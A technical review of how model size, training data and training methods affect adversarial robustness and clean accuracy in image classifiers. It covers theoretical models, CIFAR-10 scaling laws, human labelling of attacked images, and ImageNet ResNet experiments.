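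They also fit cubic splines, which are smooth curves, to a staircase. The few training points lie close to a straight line, so the ordinary fit is that line, which has a low error. Robust training adds points just beside each training point, at the same height, so the curve has to be flat there. The smoothest curve that is flat in those places swings far from the staircase where there are no data. An earlier paper on this problem, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found that the extra error shrinks as the training set grows.

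The last row of the table shows robust self-training (RST). A normally trained model labels many unlabelled inputs, and robust training then uses these along with the original data. This keeps the robust model's predictions close to the normal model's on typical inputs. In the example, RST minimizes the difference in predictions, instead of the length of the weights, among solutions whose first two weights add up to 1, which gives (10/11, 1/11, 1). Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, RST never has a higher clean error than normal training, and its robust error equals its clean error.

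The method also works well on CIFAR-10, where they used WRN-28-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Normal, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with RST | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with RST | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 3.4, or to 4.6 when the normally trained network also got the extra images. A network of this size can therefore represent a function that is more accurate and more robust than the one ordinary adversarial training produced. At least three of the 7.9 points were not due to limited capacity.

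### Random features under attack

In the three-weight example, the effect of an extra parameter depends on which one it is. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) studies a model whose size can vary smoothly, a two-layer network with N hidden units. The first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the N output weights. The true label is a linear function of d Gaussian inputs, plus noise of variance τ². Training minimizes the worst squared error within an ℓ2 distance ε of each of n examples. The paper derives an exact formula for the error under attack when N, n and d grow in proportion, and simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched it.

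With almost no attack, the error peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of examples, then falls, and is lowest for an infinitely large model. This is the well-known "double descent" curve. Attacks change the picture:

- With three examples per input dimension, no noise and a budget of up to 0.5, the best model has more parameters than examples, but beyond a certain size the error rises again.
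- With a budget of 0.1 and at least 100 examples per dimension, the error in one of their settings rises with every added parameter.
- With three examples per dimension and a budget of 1 or more, the error rises, peaks and falls, but a model that always predicts zero does better at every size.

An attack of size ε increases each error by roughly ε times the function's local slope, so steeper functions are hurt more. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a small model may be flatter because it doesn't fit its training data exactly. This is compatible with the law of robustness, which applies only to models that fit the noise.

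The budget of 1 is less informative than it looks because the attack changes the true answer, whereas an image attack is supposed to preserve it. Moving an input by 1 in the right direction changes its noiseless label by 1, as much as that label typically varies. With τ² = 0.5, even the true linear rule has an error of 2.63 under this attack, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero. The formula also gives only the error under attack, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy at each size.

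Better training can remove most of the harm. In a related model of linear classification, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) tuned robust training optimally at each size. As the number of parameters grew, two of its three measures of robust error stayed nearly flat and the third fell. No single ratio of parameters to examples was best for every amount of data.

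### Exact fits, with and without noise

The law of robustness gives a reason to stop training early when labels are noisy. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, found that not fitting the training data exactly can improve robust generalization even when every label is correct. They studied linear regression with more weights than examples, and only allowed attacks that don't change the true answer. They compared the exact fit with the smallest weight norm to ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so leaves some training error.

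The error in the learned weights has a part P along the true weight vector and a part O at right angles to it, both squared. This attacker can exploit only O, and the error under attack is

$$P+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,O+\sqrt{\frac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,O\,(P+O)}$$

With twice as many weights as examples, the exact fit has P = O = 0.25, a clean error of 0.50 and an error of 0.77 under an attack of ε = 0.4. Shrinking all the learned weights by a fifth, a cruder step than ridge regression, raises P to 0.36 and lowers O to 0.16. The clean error rises to 0.52, but the error under attack falls to 0.73. The exact fit has the lowest clean error, so in this model greater robustness comes with slightly lower accuracy. The best penalty grows with the number of weights per example.

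For classification, Donhauser and colleagues adversarially trained a logistic regression model with eight weights per example. A penalty or early stopping lowered both clean and robust error, even though the model could fit every attacked training example. They suspect that when the true rule depends on only one input, an exact fit with the largest margin spreads its weight over many inputs, and an ℓ∞ attack can exploit all of them at once. Early stopping also raised robust accuracy for small neural networks that distinguished 1s from 3s in a cleaned version of MNIST. But in the linear models, every extra weight adds an input dimension, so those results don't separate the effect of capacity from that of dimension.

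Exact fits are less robust to attack when the labels are noisy. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) considers every method that fits noisy labels exactly or nearly so, whatever its architecture. Such a method reproduces the noise at each training point, so an attacker who can reach that point can exploit the error. In a simulation with 80 examples and one input variable, a smooth fit's error rose from 0.072 without an attack to 0.158 when inputs could move by 0.05. An exact fit's error rose from 0.093 to 0.827. Adding data can make exact fits less robust, because more training points come within the attacker's reach.

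Peng and Yang conclude that no improvement in architecture can make a network optimally robust if the network fits its training labels exactly. Their conclusion holds when the number of examples n grows and the dimension d stays fixed, but it matters little for images. For small attacks the extra error is of order nr^d, where r is the attack radius. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and a radius of 8/255, this is about 10^−15 even with a dimension of only 13, so an attacker starting from a new image will almost never reach a training image. If exact fits harm image classifiers, they do so by distorting the function far from the training points, as in the staircase example.

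### When overfitting is harmless

Theorists call it benign overfitting when a model fits its training data almost perfectly yet remains robust. Earlier papers had proved that this can happen in adversarially trained linear models and two-layer networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to a simplified vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and weights each one using a mechanism called attention.

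In their model, one patch contains a signal vector, μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the class, and the others contain random noise. The two signals have the same length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles. The network has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer, and the attacker may move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where σ is the size of the noise in each of a patch's d values, and on the number of training examples N:

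| Budget τ | Condition on the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At most of order ‖μ‖/log d_h | N·SNR² at least a constant | Attention learns to find the signal; overfitting is harmless |
| Larger, up to a fraction of ‖μ‖ | N·SNR² at least of order 1/(target training loss) | Attention stays uniform and the network acts as a linear model; overfitting is harmless but training takes longer |
| ‖μ‖ or more | None helps | Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

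Here d_h is the width of the attention layer. In the first two cases,

$$\text{clean error}\le e^{-C d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2},\qquad \text{robust error}\le e^{-C d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2}$$

for some constant C. If the clean bound is e^−12, or about 0.0006%, a budget of half the signal's length reduces the exponent to a quarter and gives a robust bound of e^−3, or 5%. The true limit on τ must be below ‖μ‖. Because the signals are at right angles, an attacker with a budget of 0.71‖μ‖ can already move both to the point halfway between them, where no classifier can tell them apart.

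Overfitting is harmless here because the signal is the same in every image of a class, while the noise differs between images. With enough examples or a strong enough signal, the model learns the signal much faster than it memorizes the noise. The training labels contain no errors, so the model avoids the problem that Peng and Yang describe. Increasing the width d_h doesn't obviously help, because the perturbation budget at which attention still works shrinks slowly as d_h grows.

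Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested the condition on artificial data with 2 to 22 training examples. Accuracy rose from low to high roughly where N·SNR² passed a constant, and they report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet images with added noise. The theorem requires d to be much larger than N², which for CIFAR-10's training set would mean billions of values per patch.

### Why the models disagree

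| Model | Labels and attack | How the model is chosen | Effect of more capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran; Li and colleagues | No noise; true label unchanged | Best classifier of a given size | Needed for robustness |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | No noise; true label unchanged | Shortest exact fit | Can raise or lower clean error |
| Hassani and Javanmard | With or without noise; attack changes the true label | Adversarial training without a penalty | Often raises robust error |
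| Donhauser and colleagues | No noise; true label unchanged | Exact fit or penalized fit | Calls for a stronger penalty |
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues | Correct labels, noisy background | Adversarial training to near-zero loss | Harmless if the signal is strong |

The papers disagree mainly because they ask different questions. Nakkiran and Li et al. ask whether a good classifier of a given size exists. Adding parameters to a network never removes a function it could already represent, so by this standard more capacity can only help. The other papers ask which function training selects from the many that fit the data. Extra parameters add more such functions, some of them bad, and training may select a bad one. Enlarging a network may therefore allow it to represent a better classifier and still result in a worse one after training.

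The amount of data per parameter determines how much the selection rule matters. In the three-weight example, adding one data point leaves only one solution, and the harm disappears. Regularization changes the selection rule, so a penalty, early stopping or RST can help without changing the model's size. A model that fits noisy data exactly also memorizes the noise, and a larger perturbation budget makes the resulting errors more harmful. Once the budget is large enough to change the true answer, no model size or training method can restore full accuracy.

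None of these models is close to a deep image classifier. The results from Nakkiran and from Li and colleagues apply to deep networks but use artificial data and involve no training. The linear and random-features models are trained, but their features are fixed, whereas a deep network learns its own. The simplified transformer learns which parts of the input to attend to, but only to find one of two fixed signals. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that much wider networks had higher clean accuracy after adversarial training on the same data. Over the range of sizes they tested, any harm from extra parameters was therefore smaller than the benefit.

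## Scaling laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10

In the solvable models, the effect of extra parameters depended largely on the amount of training data. Researchers have tested this most widely on CIFAR-10. Its training set has only 50,000 images, but they have added photographs from other collections and hundreds of millions of generated images. Their experiments allow a comparison of how much robust networks gain from more parameters and from more images.

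### A grid of depths and widths

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) ran the first controlled CIFAR-10 experiment to vary both the depth and the width of WideResNets, reported in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained networks with 28 to 46 layers and width factors of 10 to 20, using standard adversarial training with a ten-step attack at ε = 8/255. They trained each size both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 extra photographs labelled by a normally trained classifier. Their test attack combined parts of AutoAttack with another strong method and gave results within 0.1 percentage points of AutoAttack's.

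| Network | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra photographs | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, extra photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 84.85% | 90.93% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| WRN-28-20 | 86.87% | 91.63% | 51.78% | 59.90% |
| WRN-46-10 | 85.98% | 91.71% | 52.02% | 59.40% |
| WRN-46-15 | 86.73% | 91.78% | 52.74% | 60.56% |
| WRN-46-20 | 87.22% | 92.08% | 53.24% | 61.14% |

WRN-46-20 has about 260 million parameters, seven times as many as WRN-28-10. When both were trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the larger network was 2.4 points more accurate on both clean and attacked images, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy was 34 points for both. When the extra photographs were added, the larger network was 1.2 points more accurate than the smaller one on clean images and 2.7 points more accurate on attacked images, and its gap was 30.9 points instead of 32.5. In the experiment by Mądry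 and colleagues, widening the network had increased this gap.

The gain in clean accuracy when training on CIFAR-10 alone is uncertain, because clean accuracy varied by ±1.20 points across ten repeated runs of WRN-28-10. Robust accuracy varied by only ±0.23 points. With the extra photographs, both varied by about ±0.25 points, so the 1.2-point gain in clean accuracy with them is better established than the larger gain without them.

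Depth was a slightly better use of parameters than width. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 have almost the same number of parameters and took about the same time to train, but the deeper network was more robust by 0.96 points without the extra photographs and by 0.66 points with them. This agrees with the later finding that the most robust WideResNet designs are deep and narrow.

Extra data helped much more than extra parameters. Adding the photographs to WRN-28-10's training data raised its clean accuracy by 6.1 points and its robust accuracy by 7.6 points.

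Gowal and colleagues trained their largest network, the 267-million-parameter WRN-70-16, outside the grid with a different recipe, which combined TRADES, a smooth activation function, a running average of the weights and a newly selected set of extra photographs. It reached 91.10% clean and 65.87% robust accuracy, compared with 89.48% and 62.76% for WRN-28-10 under the same recipe. Size therefore added 1.6 points of clean accuracy and 3.1 points of robust accuracy. The recipe had a larger effect on robustness. It raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 4.4 points over its grid result but lowered its clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Without the extra photographs, WRN-70-16 was only 0.3 points more robust than the 186-million-parameter WRN-34-20 and slightly less accurate on clean images.

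### What ten times the compute buys

Debenedetti and colleagues asked how far more computing power alone could raise robust accuracy. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, combining four sizes from 36 to 266 million parameters with two activation functions, two losses (standard adversarial training and TRADES), five numbers of attack steps from 1 to 10, and two training schedules. They trained half of the networks with a million synthetic images added. They then sorted the runs into 19 bins by training compute, took the most robust network from each bin and fitted a power law:

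$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy}=C\times(\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.023 (10^0.01), which would raise a network's robust accuracy from 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grew as compute to the power 0.95, so those 1.4 points would take about nine times as much electricity.

By this formula, going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute. This estimate is very sensitive to rounding, because the published exponent has only two decimal places. If the true value were 0.014, the factor would be about 60,000. The estimate is also a poor guide to what other training methods can do. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, while other groups had already reached 71% with more and better synthetic images.

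Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published WRN-70-16 that had 63.58% robust accuracy. They got 59.92% with what they believed were the same settings, and could not explain the difference. Their curve may therefore reflect their training code as much as adversarial training in general. They ran each configuration once, so they could not estimate the variation between runs.

The fit does not distinguish between compute used for parameters, attack steps and longer training, so its exponent also does not measure capacity. The fit covers only AutoAttack accuracy, so it cannot give the gap between clean and robust accuracy or the loss of clean accuracy.

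In a separate analysis, Debenedetti and colleagues trained a regression model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings. Synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters were among the most useful predictors. Without synthetic images, robust accuracy varied widely with the loss function and with whether training averaged the weights. When training included synthetic images, those choices mattered less and the number of parameters mattered more.

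Robust overfitting probably explains this. A WideResNet with 36 million parameters can already fit 50,000 attacked images closely, so adding parameters does little to improve the fit, and performance on new images depends on whatever limits overfitting. When a million more images are added, a small network can no longer fit them all closely, and a larger network can use its extra parameters to fit them better.

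### A formula for size and data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in a larger study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. All runs used TRADES with a weight of 5 and ten attack steps, so each training step took about nine times as much compute as a normal one. With rare exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once, so longer runs used more data.

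They also varied image quality, using seven generator settings. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. The FID of their datasets ranged from 1.65 (best) to 35.54 (worst). Gowal and colleagues had already seen that quantity is not enough when they doubled their extra photographs from 500,000 to a million. The added photographs resembled CIFAR-10 less, and robust accuracy did not improve.

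For perfect synthetic images, Bartoldson and colleagues model the loss on attacked test images as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The first term is the part of the loss that a larger network can remove, the second is the part that more images can remove, and E is what would remain with unlimited amounts of both. For imperfect images, E is multiplied by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28. Lower quality therefore raises the floor and leaves less for additional images to improve.

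If only N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches B/D^β + E. The approach is slow, because halving the first term takes 18 times as many parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is about one point higher than AutoAttack accuracy. Putting their rounded constants into both formulas gives the following predictions:

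| Parameters | Images | FID | Size term | Data term | Floor | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 5 million | 1.65 | 0.158 | 0.217 | 0.561 | 55.6% |
| 316 million | 5 million | 1.65 | 0.061 | 0.217 | 0.561 | 62.9% |
| Unlimited | 5 million | 1.65 | 0 | 0.217 | 0.561 | 67.5% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.061 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 71.0% |
| Unlimited | 100 million | 1.65 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 75.5% |
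| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

In this scaling law, going from 6 million to 316 million parameters adds seven points when training on 5 million images. But an infinitely large network trained on 5 million images would still be less robust than a 316-million-parameter network trained on 100 million. For that second network, the size term is the smallest of the three terms in the loss, at about a twelfth of the total.

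The formula probably understates the benefit of size when data is plentiful. Because it adds the two terms, it predicts the same gain from a larger network whatever the number of images, which is not what Debenedetti and colleagues found. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that their small networks had higher losses on large, good datasets than the formula predicted, as would be expected if those networks were too small. They excluded from the fit all runs that combined fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10. Including these runs changed the constants only slightly, but a sum of separate terms cannot represent a shortage of capacity that appears only with a lot of data.

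Keeping the TRADES weight constant may also put the larger networks at a disadvantage. In the width experiments by Wu, Chen and colleagues, the best weight increased with width, though those experiments used far less data.

### Smaller networks and more images

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to work out how to divide a compute budget between parameters and images. For high-quality images, both should grow at nearly the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about three times as many of each. By this rule, the most robust ordinary WideResNet at the time, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy, was too large for its training budget.

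They tested the prediction by training a smaller network, the 79-million-parameter WRN-82-8, on more images with the same compute. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 points higher than the earlier network, which was more than three times its size. A lack of parameters had therefore not limited the earlier network's robustness. With a larger compute budget, they trained the 366-million-parameter WRN-94-16 on 500 million samples and reached 73.71%.

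The record has since risen slightly, without a larger architecture than Bartoldson and colleagues used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of RobustBench models with that of normally trained ones. It includes 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 for ε = 8/255. The most robust, a WRN-94-16 modified with a method called MeanSparse, reaches 75.28% robust accuracy.

A vision transformer comes close to this record and has higher clean accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer with TRADES and 50 million generated images. ViT-B/2 has about a third as many parameters as WRN-70-16, and ViT-L/2 has about as many. An epoch in the table means 50,000 training images.

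| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean-to-robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, earlier record | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 points |
| WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 21.5 points |
| WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 points |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% | 18.3 points |
| ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs | 94.35% | 71.31% | 23.0 points |
| ViT-L/2, 2,000 epochs | 94.75% | 72.17% | 22.6 points |
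| ViT-B/2, 6,000 epochs | 94.92% | 72.52% | 22.4 points |
| ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.8 points |

The transformer rows show how a larger network compares with longer training when total training time is similar. Each training step takes about 3.3 times as long for ViT-L/2 as for ViT-B/2, so switching to the larger network increases training time about as much as training the smaller one for three times as many steps. Switching raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points and robust accuracy by 0.9, while training the smaller network longer raised them by 0.6 and 1.2. Training ViT-L/2 five times longer added another 1.0 and 2.8 points.

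The clean accuracy these networks lose to adversarial training is harder to determine, because nobody trained the same networks normally on the same images. Bunzel lists 96.0% for a normally trained WRN-28-10. Compared with that model, WRN-82-8 loses 2.9 points and WRN-94-16 loses 2.3. Compared with the best normally trained CIFAR-10 model of any kind, at 99.5%, WRN-94-16 loses 5.8 points. For WRN-70-16, Bunzel uses WRN-40-8 as the normally trained baseline, at 95.34%. This makes the loss look smaller, because even WRN-28-10, which is much smaller than WRN-70-16, is more accurate than that baseline. The average loss is 7.9 points across the 41 CIFAR-10 models whose exact architecture has a published accuracy under normal training.

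Recent models lose less clean accuracy, and most of that improvement did not require larger networks. In Gowal and colleagues' baseline, WRN-28-10 had 84.85% clean accuracy. A later version trained with generated images, which Wu, Song and colleagues use for comparison, has 92.44% clean and 67.31% AutoAttack accuracy. Measured against 96.0%, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 11.2 to 3.6 points with no change in network size. The training recipe also changed, but the new one used TRADES, which had lowered clean accuracy in Gowal and colleagues' tests. WRN-70-16, with seven times as many parameters and similar training, has only 0.8 points more clean accuracy.

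Wu, Song and colleagues found an even larger effect in a more controlled experiment, in which they trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures of real and generated images. With only real images, clean accuracy was 77.16% and accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85%. When nine tenths of the images were generated, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The difference would probably be smaller for a WideResNet, because transformers need more data than convolutional networks. Still, training with generated images raised clean accuracy by about 17 points without changing the network's size, so the network was not too small to reach the higher accuracy.

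Language models show a similar tension between data and compute. Howe and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained language models of different sizes on classification tasks, where the attacker alters text. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute, because the reduction in examples was too small to offset the extra compute per example. A model with ten times the parameters takes roughly ten times the compute per example, so it saves compute only if it needs less than a tenth as many examples. Larger models therefore help more when examples are scarce than when compute is. The measured rates don't carry over to images because text attacks differ too much from pixel changes.

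### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that even with unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, the loss would be 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that getting close to this accuracy would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their record run used a little over 10^21 operations.

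The evidence that a ceiling exists is stronger than the evidence for its height. The predicted 90% is 16 points above the 74% that their best network reached. They also fitted a second formula, which models the effect of poor images differently and matches the measured losses about equally well. Its loss floor is 0.52, which converts to a ceiling of 87%.

The conversion from loss to accuracy adds to the uncertainty. The straight line fits the trained networks closely, but it gives an accuracy of 100% at a loss of 0.34 and 126% at a loss of zero, so the actual relationship must curve at losses below the observed range. A positive floor on the loss also doesn't have to mean errors. The training labels were smoothed to give the true class a probability of 91% instead of 100%, and a network that gave the true class 91% on every image would have a loss of 0.09 while classifying them all correctly.

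### Attacked images that people misread

To find out whether the ceiling is real, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack, including some it also got wrong without an attack. GPT-4 and three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, with confidence ratings. The three researchers later labelled the clean versions too.

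On average, people correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified, while GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. Assuming people would also have been right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, their accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. Some had become unrecognizable. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the object look like one from another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. One horse, for example, looked like a dog. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

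This is compatible with the finding by Yang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much more than twice the budget apart, because they measured distances between images in the dataset. An attacker can produce images outside the dataset, and some of these look like another class even though no real photograph of that class is nearby. If an attack changes what an image shows, no network of any size should give it the original label, as in the solvable models where a large budget changes the true answer.

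The study is too small to determine the proportion of such images precisely. All three participants were on the team and knew the images had been attacked. They scored about 25 points higher on the clean versions, which implies they got roughly 11% of those wrong. These errors cover about 300 images and account for 3 of the 9.5 points between the human estimate and 100%. They made these errors because the photographs are small and blurry, and would have made them without an attack.

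The match between the two 90% figures may also be a coincidence. One is for an infinitely large network, and the other is for people viewing images made to fool one particular network. Attacks on more robust networks tend to fool people more often, so the human figure could fall as networks improve. It might also have been lower if the images had been optimized to fool the three people, which they were not.

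### Robustness and human perception

Even if the best networks are closer to human performance on this benchmark than their scores suggest, two papers from 2026 found that they still see very differently from people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident. They then estimated how many dimensions the set has from the variances λ of the samples along different directions:

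$$d=\frac{(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, d is about 10. For images that a normally trained WRN-28-10 confidently classifies as cats, d is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so almost every direction in image space leads to more such images. A set this large passes close to every photograph, which would explain why small changes to a photograph are enough to reach it.

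Across 18 networks, including one from Bartoldson and colleagues, d fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust. Nearly all the samples looked like noise to people, though horses, dogs and deer became recognizable in the most robust networks. Part of the trend may come from the confidence threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while normally trained networks often exceed 95%, so a 90% cut-off excludes much of what a robust network would classify as a cat.

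In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust ImageNet classifiers with people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. People mostly agreed with one another, and the majority answer among the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

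Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures, because pictures chosen to make two networks disagree are a hard test for those two. The 17 networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Larger networks tended to have higher clean and robust accuracy, but neither parameter count nor either kind of accuracy correlated significantly with agreement with people. With only 17 networks, which also differed in architecture and training data, the study could have missed a moderate effect of size.

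Neither paper contradicts the estimate of a ceiling near 90%. That estimate concerns images within 8/255 of a test photograph, and most of the noise images and generated pictures lie much farther away, where adversarial training does not directly constrain the network. A network could therefore reach the ceiling on CIFAR-10 and still confidently classify noise as a cat.

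## Larger convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet-1K

ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class subset of ImageNet, has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 has about 20 parameters per ImageNet-1K training image, and even Swin-L, a large transformer, has only about 150. Both ratios are far lower than that of WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, so robust networks should be most likely to lack capacity on ImageNet-1K.

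### ResNets with up to 638 layers

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, deepened ResNets by adding residual blocks and trained them only on attacked images, with a perturbation budget of ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale and 30 steps per attack. The attacks were targeted, meaning that each one pushed the network's output towards a class picked at random from the 1,000. Xie and Yuille tested with the same kind of attack, using up to 2,000 steps. These attacks are easier to resist than AutoAttack, because the chosen class usually looks nothing like the image.

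| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps | Clean-to-robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% | 19.9 points |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 43.8% | 19.7 points |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% | 20.8 points |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.2% | 20.5 points |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 46.7% | 20.5 points |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose at every step, and the gap between them stayed at about 20 points. (The paper's text gives the clean accuracy of ResNet-638 as 68.7%, which does not match its table.) Normally trained networks gained very little beyond 200 layers. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 0.5 points to their clean accuracy, while under adversarial training it added 3.3 points of clean and 2.4 points of robust accuracy.

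The normally trained ResNet-152 had 78.9% clean accuracy, so adversarial training lowered it by 16.8 points. For ResNet-338 the drop was about 14.0 points. If a normally trained ResNet-638 is no more accurate than a normally trained ResNet-338, its drop was about 12.2 points, and quadrupling the depth reduced the drop by a little over a quarter.

Depth improved clean and robust accuracy together, which is good evidence for the capacity explanation. By contrast, a ResNet-152 trained with a weaker attack, of five steps instead of 30, reached 66.9% clean accuracy, nearly as much as ResNet-638, but its robust accuracy fell to 37.8%. Xie and Yuille suggest that a 152-layer network underfits attacked images, though they don't report training accuracy, which would have tested this directly. The gains from individual increases in depth are also small. Going from 152 to 200 layers added 1.6 points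 of robust accuracy, while halving ResNet-152's batch size from 4,096 to 2,048 images added 1.1.

### Batch normalization and clean training images

The same paper contains evidence that part of the accuracy loss has another cause. ResNets use batch normalization, which subtracts the mean of each channel inside the network and divides by its standard deviation. During training, the network computes these statistics from the current batch of images, but at test time it uses averages stored during training.

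Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 on batches that mixed clean images with their attacked versions, much as Kurakin and colleagues had done with Inception v3. They then changed which images they trained on and how the network normalized them. All the networks below have the same depth and width.

| Training images | Normalization | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked | Batch, shared | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
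| Attacked only | Batch | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Clean and attacked | Batch, separate; tested with the attacked-image set | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Clean and attacked | Batch, separate; tested with the clean-image set | 79.3% | not given | not given |
| Clean and attacked | Group | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |

Removing the clean images from training nearly doubled robust accuracy under the long attack but lowered clean accuracy by 15.7 points. Under ten-step PGD, the network trained on the mixture had appeared more robust.

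They explain this by treating clean and attacked images as two different populations. In the channels they sampled, attacked images produced larger means and variances, so statistics computed from a mixed batch fit neither kind of image well. They therefore gave the network a separate set of batch normalization layers for each kind of image, while sharing all the convolutional filters. The network was as accurate as a normally trained one when it used the clean set, and almost as robust as the network trained only on attacked images when it used the attacked set.

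The first two rows of the table could be two points on a trade-off curve, so they are weak evidence about capacity on their own. The results with separate batch normalization layers are more informative. The filters hold nearly all the parameters, and the same filters supported either 79.3% clean accuracy or 38.3% robust accuracy, so there were enough filters to extract what each task requires. In another test, Xie and Yuille took the network trained only on attacked images and retrained just its batch normalization layers on clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, recovering almost two thirds of the loss. When they instead kept the filters from normal training and retrained the batch normalization layers on attacked images, robust accuracy was 0%.

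Neither experiment produced a single network that handled both altered and unaltered images, because someone has to choose the set of layers before knowing whether an image has been altered. A single function that handles both might still need more capacity.

Group normalization avoids that objection because it computes its statistics from each image separately, so clean and attacked images can't affect one another. The network trained with it on both kinds of image had 5.2 points more clean accuracy than the one trained only on attacked images, with practically the same robustness. Going from 152 to 638 layers raised clean accuracy by the same amount. If group normalization does as well as batch normalization under normal training, at least 5 of the roughly 17 points that ResNet-152 lost were not due to its size. Xie and Yuille did not train a group-normalized network on attacked images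 alone, so part of the gain may come from having clean images in the loss.
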